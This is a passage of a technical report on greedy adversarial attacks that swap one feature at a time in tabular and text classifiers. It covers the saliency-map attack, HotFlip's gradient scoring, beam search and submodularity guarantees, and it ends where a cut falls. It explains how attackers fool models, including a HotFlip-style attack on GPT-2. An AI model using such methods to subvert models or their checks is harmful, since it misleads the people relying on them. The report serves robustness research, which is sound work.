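# Greedy adversarial attacks that change one feature at a time to a realistic value, in tabular and text data

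## The attack in outline and the terms it needs

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the input of a machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) traces the subject back to 2004 and to emails written to get past spam filters. Later research concentrated on images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. A word or a job category can't be changed slightly in this way, so an attacker targeting a model that processes film reviews or loan applications usually replaces a few entries with other realistic values. A common method is greedy search, which makes the single most promising change, keeps it, and repeats the process on the result.

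### A refused loan

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a woman who applies for a loan through a bank's online portal. She enters her age, salary, capital, number of open loans and number of pets, and a model rejects her application. The model would accept her if she earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer open loan. It would also accept her if she reported two more pets than she has.

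Suppose the refusal was correct. If her salary really rises and she pays off a loan, her finances improve and approval may well be right. Inventing pets leaves her finances unchanged, so refusal is still correct, but the model approves her. It gives weight to something irrelevant to whether she will repay, and the bank probably won't ask her to prove she has the pets.

Freiesleben defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that gets a different, incorrect prediction. The salary-and-loan case is a counterfactual explanation, meaning the closest input that gets a different prediction, right or wrong. Freiesleben distinguishes the two by imagining a perfect classifier. It would still have counterfactuals, since some applicants deserve the loan, but it would have no adversarial examples, because it never errs. The same optimisation can find both, so a flipped prediction alone doesn't show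 whether the search has found a mistake.

A false salary is a more awkward case because the form then describes a person who deserves the loan. The model's decision is correct for the form but wrong for the actual applicant, so checking payslips is a better remedy than improving the model. Studies of attacks on credit models mostly leave this out. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) describes its own gradient attacks as "stylised approximations" that don't fully capture the checks lenders run on borrowers.

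### The vocabulary

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "approve" or "refuse". A feature is one part of the input that the attack can change, either a column of a table row or a word or character of a text. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one.

The loss is a number that grows as the model gives the correct label a lower probability. It is often the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.11 when the probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%. The gradient is the set of rates at which the loss changes as each input number changes slightly. One backward pass through the model computes them all.

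Models compute with numbers, so words and categories must be converted to numbers. A one-hot vector has a 1 in the position for its word or category and 0 everywhere else. With three kinds of housing, for example, "owner" might be (1, 0, 0) and "tenant" (0, 1, 0). An embedding is a denser list of numbers that represents a word or category, either inside the model or in a separate space where similar words lie close together. Lei and colleagues' classifiers used embeddings with 300 numbers per word.

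The edit budget is the largest number or share of features that the attack may change. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) allowed changes to 10% of the characters in a news text, and Lei and colleagues allowed changes to 20% of the words.

A white-box attacker can see the model's internals, including its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, which may be probabilities or just the predicted label. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and counted 61 attacks, of which 32 were black-box, 23 white-box and 6 in between. A black-box attacker can still use gradients by building a substitute model, attacking that, and hoping that the altered input also fools the target model.

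Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs whose prediction the attack changes as intended. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs after the attack. Either figure is easy to misread without its denominator. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test inputs correctly, and an attacker targets those 90 and changes the prediction for 45. The success rate is 50%. Robust accuracy over all 100 inputs is 45%, because the ten that the model originally got wrong still count as wrong. The two figures add up to 100% only when both cover just the inputs that the model originally got right.

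### The problem and the loop

Write the original input as *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), its correct label as *y*, and the loss as *J*. Each feature has a candidate set, the replacement values that the attack may use for it. Let *R* be the set of inputs that draw only on those candidates and also meet every other realism constraint, that is, any condition meant to keep the changed input believable. The attacker looks for

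$$\max_{x'} \; J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \#\{i : x'_i \neq x_i\} \le m \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in R$$

The attacker tries to make the loss as large as possible while changing at most *m* features and keeping the input realistic. Lei and colleagues maximise the probability of the attacker's desired label, which is equivalent when there are only two labels. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, instead require the prediction to flip and minimise how noticeable the change is.

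Nobody can solve this by trying everything. A text of 100 words with 15 candidates for each word has about 57 trillion versions that differ in exactly five places, and Lei and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known that always finds the best answer. Greedy search settles for less:

1. Run the model on the current input and compute the gradient of the loss.
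2. Score every feature that the attacker may still change. The score can be the size of the gradient at that feature, or the best first-order estimate among its candidates (the gradient multiplied by the change that a replacement makes in the input's numbers).
3. Choose the feature with the highest score.
4. Put each of its candidate values in turn, throw out any that break a realism constraint, and run the model on the rest.
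5. Keep the value that raises the loss most.
6. Test the prediction. Stop if it has flipped, or if the edit budget has run out.
7. Otherwise go back to step 1 with the changed input.

For the 100-word text, five rounds of this cost 75 trial runs of the model and five gradient computations.

Published attacks vary almost every step. Lei and colleagues pick the five words with the largest gradients, test combinations of replacements for them, and continue until the wanted label reaches a probability of 70%. Ebrahimi and colleagues rank all possible swaps by first-order estimate, which avoids most of the trial runs in step 4. An attack can also work without the gradient. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) describes a search that scores a feature by masking it with a neutral reference value and reading the model's output, then picks a replacement for the chosen feature while holding the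 others fixed.

Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, object that greedy search never revisits a substitution, so each one reduces the combinations it can still reach. It can easily miss two changes that flip the prediction together but have no effect separately.

### Why a category has to jump

Attacks on images need none of this. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. It moves every pixel at once by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Pixel values range from 0 to 255, and a pixel changed from 120 to 122 still has a realistic value. Each shift has little effect alone, but their combined effect on the loss can be large. One image classifier in the 2014 experiments misclassified 89.4% of the altered images.

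The same step applied to the housing column moves "owner" from (1, 0, 0) to something like (0.98, 0.02, 0), which matches no housing category and can't be entered on the bank's form. The nearest real alternative is (0, 1, 0), a complete swap. Every swap in one-hot code also has the same length, since one position loses a 1 and another gains it, so distance can't be used to tell a trivial substitution from a drastic one. Embeddings put some words closer together than others, but a point halfway between two words generally doesn't correspond to a word.

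This is also why the loop tests candidates instead of relying on the gradient. The gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes, but a swap is a large change, and the loss may respond to it quite differently.

In numeric columns, an attacker can change an income by a few euros, but an age has to be a whole number and can't be negative. Ballet and colleagues propose clipping values to each column's natural range and rounding where the column requires it. Rounding can undo an attack, since a number of pets changed from 1 to 1.3 rounds back to 1.

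Some image attacks also work on tables. On four credit datasets, Ballet and colleagues found that DeepFool succeeded on more than 99% of inputs, while the fast gradient sign method, another image attack, succeeded on between 0% and 59%. But they had dropped every unordered category beforehand and treated whole-number columns as continuous, so they didn't test the attacks on features that can only change in jumps between values. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) does include categories. It compares attacks with and without constraints and tracks their effect on a column named "State". With constraints, the black-box method HopSkipJumpAttack produced records that respect the logic of the table, which its unconstrained version did not, and the constraints added little running time.

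### Valid, plausible, and still deserving the same label

A realistic replacement value can mean three separate things, and an attack can manage any of them without the others.

An input is valid if it satisfies the data's formal rules on allowed types, ranges, categories and relations between columns. Software can check these rules. An age of −3 is invalid, and so is a housing type that is 98% owner.

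An input is plausible if it looks ordinary to a person who knows the data. A loan application that lists a high income and no job may break no database rule, but a loan officer may still question it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines plausibility through tests that people typically carry out by hand, because plausibility is hard to check automatically.

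A realistic change to one feature can also change the correct label. In an example from Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, changing "employed" to "unemployed" on a loan application gives a valid, plausible record that differs in only one feature, but a model that then refuses the loan is right to do so. Ebrahimi and colleagues make the same point with "this was a good movie", where replacing "good" with "bad" should flip the prediction. A change can also be unrealistic and leave the correct label as it was. Their character-level attack turned "mood" into "mooP" in a news item about Soweto, which moved the model's prediction from "World" to "Sci/Tech". The change is obviously a typing error, and a reader still knows what the item is about. Of the examples so far, the two extra pets come closest to meeting all three demands.

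Terms vary between fields, and "validity" is easy to misread. Text researchers often use it to mean that the label is unchanged, and use "naturalness" for plausibility. Researchers on tabular data tend to say "feasibility" for what this report calls validity, and "semantic preservation" when the meaning, and with it the label, stays the same.

Text attacks that count as successes often fail the label test. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed original and attacked reviews to 378 people, who gave the attacked ones the correct sentiment 71.86% of the time. The same readers were correct on only 88.78% of the original reviews, so the attacks explain only part of the errors. Results varied widely by method. Readers were correct 55.4% of the time for two of the nine attacks, little better than chance, and 74.8%, 85.9% and 86.8% of the time for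 the three that use greedy search. The attacks did worse on plausibility, with readers marking 60.3% of the attacked texts as computer-altered.

Other studies also found that attacked texts often lose their original label. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a review in which the attack replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". Paid workers who checked 5,581 of its examples found the original label intact in 67.6%. In Guo and colleagues' 2026 test of five newer attacks, ten volunteers gave short film reviews their original label between 63% and 70% of the time. For long reviews the figure reached 91%, perhaps because a few odd words matter less among two hundred. The wording of the question also matters. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that people may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, and proposes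 having judges rate whether the meaning is preserved.

There is much less evidence for tables. Most people can tell whether a film review is positive, but judging a credit record takes an expert. Of the 53 papers in the 2025 review of tabular attacks, 23 focused on whether the changed records were feasible, and only one, by Ballet and colleagues, explicitly examined plausibility. They modelled the expert's attention to each column by how strongly it correlates with the outcome, and used no human judges.

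## Choosing one change by its gradient, 2015 to 2018

Each round of a greedy attack involves choosing which feature to change and what to change it to. The earliest gradient attacks used the gradient for only one of these choices. In 2015 a group led by Nicolas Papernot used it to choose pixels in images of handwritten digits, and gave every chosen pixel the same new value. In 2016 Papernot and others used it to choose replacement words in film reviews, but had no rule for choosing which word to replace. In 2017 HotFlip ranked every combination of position and replacement by a single score.

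### A map of useful pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which tries to make a neural network give a particular wrong label while changing as few features as possible. A neural network is a model that passes its input through successive layers of simple calculations.

The attack starts from what Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative, which is the network's Jacobian. The network has one output *F*ⱼ for each label *j*, and the Jacobian is the table of rates ∂*F*ⱼ/∂*x*ᵢ at which each output changes as each feature *x*ᵢ changes slightly. The gradient of the loss, with one number per feature, is enough to find a change that increases the loss, but the Jacobian also shows which wrong label a change favours, because it has a number for each pair of feature and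 label.

A toy network shows why these rates are useful. Papernot and colleagues trained it to compute the logical AND of two inputs after rounding each to 0 or 1. The network outputs 0.11 for (1, 0.37) and 0.95 for (1, 0.43), although the correct answer is 0 for both because the second input rounds to 0. The derivative is large around those two points and small wherever either input is close to 0, so an attacker who computes it knows where a small change to an input will greatly change the output.

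The saliency map turns the table into one score per feature. For a target label *t*, the score for raising feature *i* is

$$S(x,t)_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

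The top line rules out any feature whose increase would lower the target label's output or raise the combined output of the other labels. Among the remaining features, the product is largest for those whose increase strongly raises the target's output and strongly lowers the others' combined output. The same formula with the signs reversed scores features by the effect of decreasing them.

If the outputs were probabilities, one of the two conditions would be redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so the other labels together lose exactly what the target gains, and the score is the square of the target's derivative. Papernot and colleagues used the raw outputs that the network computes just before it converts them to probabilities, because the conversion produces extreme derivatives. Raw outputs can all rise together, so both conditions matter. Yuan, He and colleagues report in their 2017 survey,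 *Adversarial Examples*, that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later ran the attack on the probabilities. The two versions of the attack may therefore choose different pixels.

The basic algorithm computes the forward derivative, builds the map, raises the top-scoring feature by a fixed amount, and repeats until the network outputs the target label or the budget runs out. When Papernot and colleagues tried it on images, very few single pixels both raised the target's output and lowered the others, so they searched for pairs of pixels. In their example, one pixel raises the target's output at a rate of 5 but also raises the others at a rate of 0.1. A second lowers the others at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target at a rate of 0.5. Neither meets both conditions alone, but changing them together raises the target at a rate of 4.5 and lowers the others at a rate of 5.9, so the pair does.

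The test used MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and a small network called LeNet. The attack set each chosen pixel straight to full intensity and could not change it again. Papernot and colleagues took 30,000 images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong digits, for a total of 270,000 attacks. The network gave the intended wrong digit in 97.10% of them. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784, and no attack could change more than 112. Lowering intensities instead succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

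Attacks failed most often when they tried to get a digit classified as a 1 or a 7, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy targets. That may be because the attack could only add bright pixels, and a 1 has few of them.

Realism was hardly an issue in this setting, because any pixel intensity between 0 and 1 is valid, including full intensity. The equivalent in a loan table would be to set one column after another to its maximum, which would soon look odd. Papernot and colleagues wrote that people cannot perceive the changes, but they measured whether people could still read the digit. Paid workers read 95.3% of the unaltered images correctly. They still read most of the altered ones correctly, about 90% when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels and 71% above that. The attack always increased the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so the altered images did look different,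 and a simple check could have caught them.

Searching for pairs takes a lot of computation. An image of 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs, and the attack took less than a second. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion pairs. Papernot and colleagues expected the method to work on larger networks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, however, Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, because the pair search needed too much computation. They also found that the attack's success drops sharply without that search.

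### A word chosen by its signs

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) presents an attack on a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative. A recurrent network processes a text one word at a time and carries a state from each word to the next, which creates a loop in the calculation. The 2015 method did not allow for loops, so Papernot and colleagues unrolled the loop into a chain and computed the derivatives along it. With only two labels, any change that lowers the probability of one raises the probability of the other, so the attack needs no saliency map.

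The harder problem was what to put in the text. The network received each word as an embedding of 128 numbers, and only the 10,000 words in its dictionary had one. Papernot and colleagues therefore used the derivative as a compass. For the word at position *i*, with embedding *x*ᵢ, they took the derivative *J*ᵢ of the current label's output with respect to each of the 128 numbers, and kept only the signs. They then looked for the dictionary word *z* that minimises

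$$\left\| \operatorname{sgn}(x_i - z) - \operatorname{sgn}(J_i) \right\|$$

Suppose embeddings had only four numbers and the gradient's signs were (+, −, +, +). The current label's output then falls if the first, third and fourth numbers go down and the second goes up. The best replacement is a word whose embedding differs from the original word's in as many of those directions as possible.

This match is crude because a number that barely affects the output counts as much as the most influential one, and a word slightly in the right direction ties with one much further in that direction. Papernot and colleagues also did not specify which position to change next. Their loop replaces words until the prediction flips, with no limit on the number of edits.

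The attack worked on all 2,000 reviews that Papernot and colleagues tried. It changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words. But they had trained the network on these same reviews, and it had labelled all of them correctly before the attack. On reviews it had not seen, the network was right only 78.21% of the time, even without an attack. They gave no attack results for those reviews, so it's hard to know whether the average of about nine words would hold for new ones.

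One of the reviews reads "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The attack replaced "I" with "Excellent", which changed the network's prediction from negative to positive. The new sentence is ungrammatical, because "Excellent" is an adjective and can't be the subject of "wouldn't rent". It also doesn't keep the original meaning, because a word of praise has replaced the reference to the reviewer.

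Nothing in the method discourages this, because any word in the dictionary is a candidate and the signs only show which words would lower the "negative" output. A strongly positive word lowers it wherever it is placed. A reader would probably still take the review as negative, since "wouldn't rent this one" is intact, so the network has made a real mistake. But the sentence does not read as ordinary English. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

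### HotFlip's score for a swap

Ebrahimi and colleagues cited the "Excellent" example as a change that loses the meaning. Their attack, HotFlip, scores each swap directly by a first-order estimate of how much it would change the loss.

In one-hot code, replacing character *a* with character *b* at position *i* adds a vector *v* with −1 in *a*'s entry, +1 in *b*'s entry, and 0 everywhere else in the text. Multiplying the gradient by *v* leaves only two terms:

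$$J(x+v) - J(x) \;\approx\; \nabla J \cdot v \;=\; \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

The estimate is the gradient's entry for the new character minus its entry for the old one. The gradient has an entry for the new character even though it isn't in the text yet. That entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if a little of the character were mixed in at that position. Suppose that at the last letter of "mood" the entries are 0.2 for "d", 1.7 for "P" and −0.4 for "e". Then changing "d" to "P" should raise the loss by about 1.5, and changing it to "e" should lower it by about 0.6. The attacker does this subtraction for every character at every position and picks the change with the largest result.

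The same formula works for words. If *g*ᵢ is the gradient with respect to the embedding at position *i*, and *e*ₐ and *e*_b are the embeddings of the old and new words, the chain rule turns the score into (*e*_b − *e*ₐ) · *g*ᵢ. The film-review attack that Papernot and colleagues published in 2016 used only the signs of the gradient and the embedding difference, while HotFlip uses their sizes too. Scores for different positions are on the same scale, so the attacker can choose the position and the replacement together.

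Insertions and deletions can also be treated as series of swaps. Inserting a letter, for example, pushes the rest of the word one place to the right. Ebrahimi and colleagues add up the estimates for the swaps and scale the total down according to the length of the series, since longer series would otherwise have an advantage.

HotFlip runs the model once forward and once backward, whatever the size of the alphabet, then subtracts gradient values and sorts the results. Testing every swap takes far more runs. For a text of 44 characters and an alphabet of 80, finding the best single swap by trial means running the model on 44 × 79 = 3,476 altered texts, and finding the best pair takes nearly six million runs. Swapping words takes even more, because a dictionary replaces the alphabet. A 71-word review and a 10,000-word dictionary allow about 710,000 single swaps.

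### Keeping several versions alive

Beam search generalizes greedy search by keeping several altered texts from each round instead of one. With a beam width of 10, the attacker computes a gradient for each of ten altered texts, scores every possible next swap in all of them, and keeps the ten most promising results for the next round.

The extra versions protect against a poor first choice. Suppose swap A raises the loss most by itself, but swaps B and C together would flip the prediction. Greedy search keeps only A. Beam search also keeps B, if B ranks among the top ten, and finds C in the next round. It can still miss pairs in which neither swap looks useful alone. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) gives the double negative as an example.

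Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked each text in the beam by the sum of the first-order estimates for the changes made to it. For a beam of width *b* and a budget of *r* changes, this takes about *br* forward and *br* backward passes. Measuring the true loss of every candidate would take about *br* times the length of the text times the size of the alphabet in forward passes. They timed both approaches on 100 texts averaging 44 characters, with a beam width of 10 for the gradient version and 5 for the true-loss version. Both fooled the classifier on every text.

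| Changes needed | Texts, true loss | Time, true loss | Texts, gradient | Time, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 10.3 s | 34% | 0.11 s |
| 2 | 29% | 70.2 s | 29% | 0.93 s |
| 3 or more | 12% | 705 s | 37% | 2.7 s |

The gradient version was roughly 75 to 260 times faster, fast enough to generate attacks while training a model. But it needed about one more change per text on average. For at least a quarter of the texts, it missed a change that would have been enough on its own.

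### How far to trust the estimate

Those misses come from treating the loss as a straight line. If the gradient can change at a rate of at most λ along the swap, a standard bound on the error is

$$\left| \, J(x+v) - J(x) - \nabla J \cdot v \, \right| \;\le\; \frac{\lambda \lVert v \rVert^2}{2} \;=\; \lambda$$

The last step holds because a one-hot swap always has a squared length of 2. The estimate is therefore reliable only when the predicted gain is large compared with λ, and attackers usually don't know λ.

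In a follow-up to HotFlip, *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) checked the estimate on machine translation. They made the best-looking swap in every word of each German test sentence and compared the predicted rise in loss with the true one. The rank correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that both measures put the sentences in the same order. They concluded that the estimate is good enough for ranking changes, which seems a little generous. Both quantities were totals over a whole sentence, so longer sentences would tend to score higher on both, and an attacker needs to rank the candidate swaps within one sentence.

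*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies image attacks that, like the saliency map attack, may change a few pixels to any value. On nine image classifiers, the correlation between the effect of adding a pixel to the attack as predicted by the gradient and its true effect was only 0.10 to 0.28. On two classifiers trained to resist such attacks, it was negative. The paper recommends using the gradient to propose changes and keeping a change only if it improves the true loss. Without this check, the attack's failure rate rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

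The same holds for text. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a HotFlip-style attack on small language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. They picked 30% of the positions at random, used the gradient to shortlist replacements for each, and kept the one that raised the true loss most. On GPT-2 (2019), the average loss was 3.92 on clean text. It rose to 8.91 with a shortlist of one, where they used the replacement ranked highest by the gradient as long as it raised the loss, and to 11.65 with a shortlist of 100.

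Random tokens gave a loss of about 8.5, so the gradient's top-ranked token was barely better than a random one. The gradient was still useful for shortlisting tokens. With a shortlist of 50, the attack did more damage than random tokens at the same positions on all six models that Chan and colleagues tested. Good replacements usually ranked near the top, but often not first.

In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues ranked candidates in the beam search by the true loss so far plus the estimated increase from the next change. This worked better than adding up the estimates for every change. In the original HotFlip experiments on classifiers, using the true loss in this way had made almost no difference.

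### Misspelled news

The main test of HotFlip used AG's News, a collection of short news items in four classes: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The classifier processed the text character by character. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one change per word and set the beam width to 10.

An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong label with confidence at or above a set threshold. With the threshold at 0.9, beam search still fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the items. Greedy search did worse, and fell furthest behind when the threshold was high. One likely reason is that confident errors take more changes (about 5% of the characters on average, compared with about 4% for a threshold of 0.5), and each extra round is another chance for an early mistake to affect the result. Making the same number of changes at random fooled the classifier 2.7%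 of the time at the 0.5 threshold. A beam search guided by random numbers instead of gradients succeeded 6.2% of the time, so most of the success came from the gradient rather than the search.

A character-level network builds its representation of a word from the letters, so changing one character can move that representation close to an unrelated word's. After the attack turned "local" into "loral", the nearest words in the network's representation were "moral", "Moral" and "coral". With an exclamation mark in the middle, "past" was close to "pasturing" and "pasture".

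The realism constraint here was unusual because it required that the changed word not be a real word. A real word could change the correct output. In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues gave the German example of changing "nacht" (night) to "nackt" (naked), after which a translation that mentions nudity would be correct. The rule helps preserve the correct label, but it means every altered text contains a visible misspelling.

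Readers coped well with the misspellings. In a test on 600 news items, half of them altered, paid workers had a median accuracy of 87.49% on clean items and 85.71% on altered ones. The gap was about 8 percentage points for the share of items that all three workers labelled correctly.

### What happened when the words had to fit

Swapping whole words is riskier for the meaning, so Ebrahimi and colleagues added constraints for their word-level test. The target was a classifier of film-review sentences as positive or negative. A replacement had to meet these conditions:

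- Its embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for a right angle.
- It was the same part of speech, which alone would have ruled out "Excellent" for "I".
- The original was not a stop word, meaning a very common word such as "the" or "of", because replacing these usually breaks the grammar.
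- It was not just another form of the original word.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also had to fix the similarity test, because standard word2vec embeddings put "good" and "bad" close together, although the two are opposites in a film review. So they used word2vec embeddings that they had trained further on the review data.

Under these constraints, the attack found only 41 successful examples, each with one or two changed words. Ebrahimi and colleagues report this as 2% of the test sentences that the classifier originally got right, but it should be nearer 2.6%, calculated from the size of the test set and the classifier's error rate of 13.95%. For 32 of the 41, at least four out of five paid workers agreed that the meaning had not changed.

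The examples are far subtler than "Excellent wouldn't rent". In one, a reviewer calls "enigma" a good name for a deliberately obtuse film. Changing "good" to "terrific" makes the classifier label the sentence positive, though it still mocks the film. Other changes pass every test on the list but produce incorrect English, such as changing "culkin exudes none of the charm" to "culkin infuses none of the charm".

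This is an early measurement of how much requiring realistic changes reduces an attacker's success, but the size of the drop depends on the comparison. Comparing the 2% with the 100% on film reviews in 2016 or the 90% on news items would be misleading, because the models, text lengths and edit budgets all differed. The drop also depends on which candidate words are allowed. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that lowering the similarity threshold to 0.6 yields more examples, but of lower quality, and later researchers built their synonym lists in other ways.

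The same experiment allows a fairer comparison, because Ebrahimi and colleagues also let the attack replace one word with a legible misspelling that was not in the classifier's vocabulary. The classifier treats all unknown words alike, so it loses whatever the original word contributed. This attack fooled the same classifier 22.1% of the time, about ten times as often as the constrained attack, even though the constrained attack could change two words.

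## When one-at-a-time search comes close to the best attack, 2018 to 2022

A greedy attack may fail because no attack exists within the budget, or because the search made a poor early choice when a different one would have worked. It is hard to tell which, and the difference matters to anyone who uses attacks to measure a model's robustness. In 2018 Lei and colleagues looked for conditions that guarantee greedy search comes close to the best attack. Later researchers tested how close it comes on intrusion logs, medical records and gene sequences.

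### Why the exact problem is hard

An attacker with *k* options for each of *n* features faces *k*ⁿ possible inputs, but the problem is hard only when the effect of one change depends on the others. If every change added a fixed amount to the wrong label's score, the attacker could find the best replacement for each feature separately and make the *m* most useful ones. Lei and colleagues point out that an attack that relies entirely on first-order estimates treats the model as if it worked this way, so it needs only one gradient and a sort.

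Their proof that the general problem is NP-hard uses subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. They turn each number into a word that contributes that number to a total, and give each word one possible replacement, which contributes zero. The classifier's score for the wrong label is highest when the total equals the target. Finding the best attack on this classifier would therefore also solve subset sum, which is itself NP-hard.

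A small example also shows how greedy search can miss the best attack. The numbers 6, 7, 12 and 15 add up to 40, and the attack tries to bring the total to 27 by replacing some of them with 0. Replacing the 12 brings the total to 28, closer than any other single change. Every further replacement moves the total away from 27, so the search stops there. The best attack replaces the 6 and the 7, which brings the total to exactly 27.

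The proof shows that finding the best attack is hard in the worst case, but it may be much easier for a classifier trained on film reviews.

### Gains that shrink

Greedy search does well when changes get in each other's way rather than help each other. Let *f*(*S*) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only features in the set *S*. The function *f* is submodular if, whenever *S* is contained in a larger set *T* and feature *i* is in neither,

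$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T)$$

Submodularity means that changing a feature adds at least as much to *f* after a small set of changes as after a larger set that contains them. Suppose the wrong label's score starts at 10. Changing feature A raises it to 40, changing feature B raises it to 35, and changing both raises it to 55. B adds 25 by itself but only 15 after A, so returns diminish. If changing both raised the score to 80, B would add 40 after A, and *f* would not be submodular.

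For submodular functions that never fall as the set grows, George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. The argument is short. Suppose the best attack makes *m* changes. Together they would close the whole gap between the current score and the best score. Because returns diminish, their separate gains add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them closes 1/*m* of it alone. Greedy search picks a change at least as good as that one. After *m* rounds, the part of the gap still open is at most

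$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^m \le \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.37$$

With five changes the bound is a little better, and greedy search gets at least 67% of the best gain.

This guarantee covers only the score, so the prediction may still not flip. Suppose it flips at a score of 50. If the best attack raises the score from 10 to 80, greedy search is sure to reach at least 54, which is enough. If the best attack reaches only 60, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only about 42, so it may fail even though a successful attack exists.

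The guarantee also assumes a more thorough search than the usual loop. Because *f*(*S*) is the best score over every way of filling in the features in *S*, the search would have to reconsider earlier replacements in each round, but the usual loop keeps them fixed.

A defender can use the same guarantee to rule out attacks. If flipping the prediction needs a gain of 40 and greedy search on a submodular model gains only 20, the best attack can gain at most 20 ÷ 0.63, or about 32, so no attack within the same budget works. Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, use greedy search to certify the robustness of classifiers that meet a mild smoothness condition.

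### Changes that need each other

Lei and colleagues give two theorems about text classifiers for which *f* is submodular. The first covers a simplified convolutional network. Such a network passes a set of filters along the text, and each filter measures how well a short window of words matches some pattern. The network keeps only each filter's highest response anywhere in the text, then adds these up with weights. The theorem has these conditions:

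- The windows don't overlap.
- None of the final weights is negative.
- No replacement lowers any filter's response.
- The network has no softmax (the last step, which turns scores into probabilities) and no dropout (random switching-off of some of its units).

Returns diminish here because only a filter's highest response across the text counts. If one change raises that response from 0 to 5, and another elsewhere in the text would raise it from 0 to 7 on its own, the second adds only 2 after the first.

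The theorem is broader than its proof supports, however. The proof deals with windows of one word and treats longer windows as essentially the same, but they differ when the attacker changes words individually. Suppose a filter responds only to the phrase "pretty good", and a review calls a film "fairly decent". Neither "pretty decent" nor "fairly good" triggers the filter, but changing both words does. This filter can meet every condition on the list, yet the second change has more effect after the first than it would alone.

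Greedy search misses this pair. Suppose "pretty good" adds 40 to the score, but only when both words are in place, and two unrelated swaps add 5 each. With a budget of two changes, greedy search takes the unrelated swaps and gains 10, a quarter of what the pair would have added. The gradient may not help either, because it is also zero if the filter's response stays at exactly zero until both words are in place.

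Even with one-word windows, the argument can fail when a word has several candidates. Suppose one candidate for the first word triggers filters P and Q, and another triggers only R. The second word's only candidate triggers P, and the third word's triggers Q. If each triggered filter adds 1 to the attacker's score, the attacker can score 2 by changing the first word, and no more than 2 by changing the first and third. If all three words may change, the attacker can use the first word's other candidate to trigger R and score 3. So allowing the third word to change adds nothing when only the first may already change, but adds 1 when the first two may.

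The second theorem is sounder but describes a tiny model. It concerns a recurrent network whose entire memory of the text is a single number, which it updates at each word by

$$h_t = \phi(w\,h_{t-1} + \mathbf{m} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{t-1} + b)$$

Here **v** is the word's embedding, and *w*, **m** and *b* are weights learned in training. The theorem requires *w* and the output weight to be positive, and φ to increase at a decreasing rate. An increase in *h* then has less effect the higher *h* already is. The theorem still holds when a word has several candidates, because each affects the network through one number and the attacker can choose the candidate with the largest.

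The classifiers that Lei and colleagues attacked did not meet these conditions. Their convolutional network read windows of three words and used dropout, and their recurrent network had 512 hidden units instead of one. The theorems explain how gains can shrink, but the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to those models.

### Five words in each round

The attack that Lei and colleagues built looks for combinations as well as single changes. Each round has four steps:

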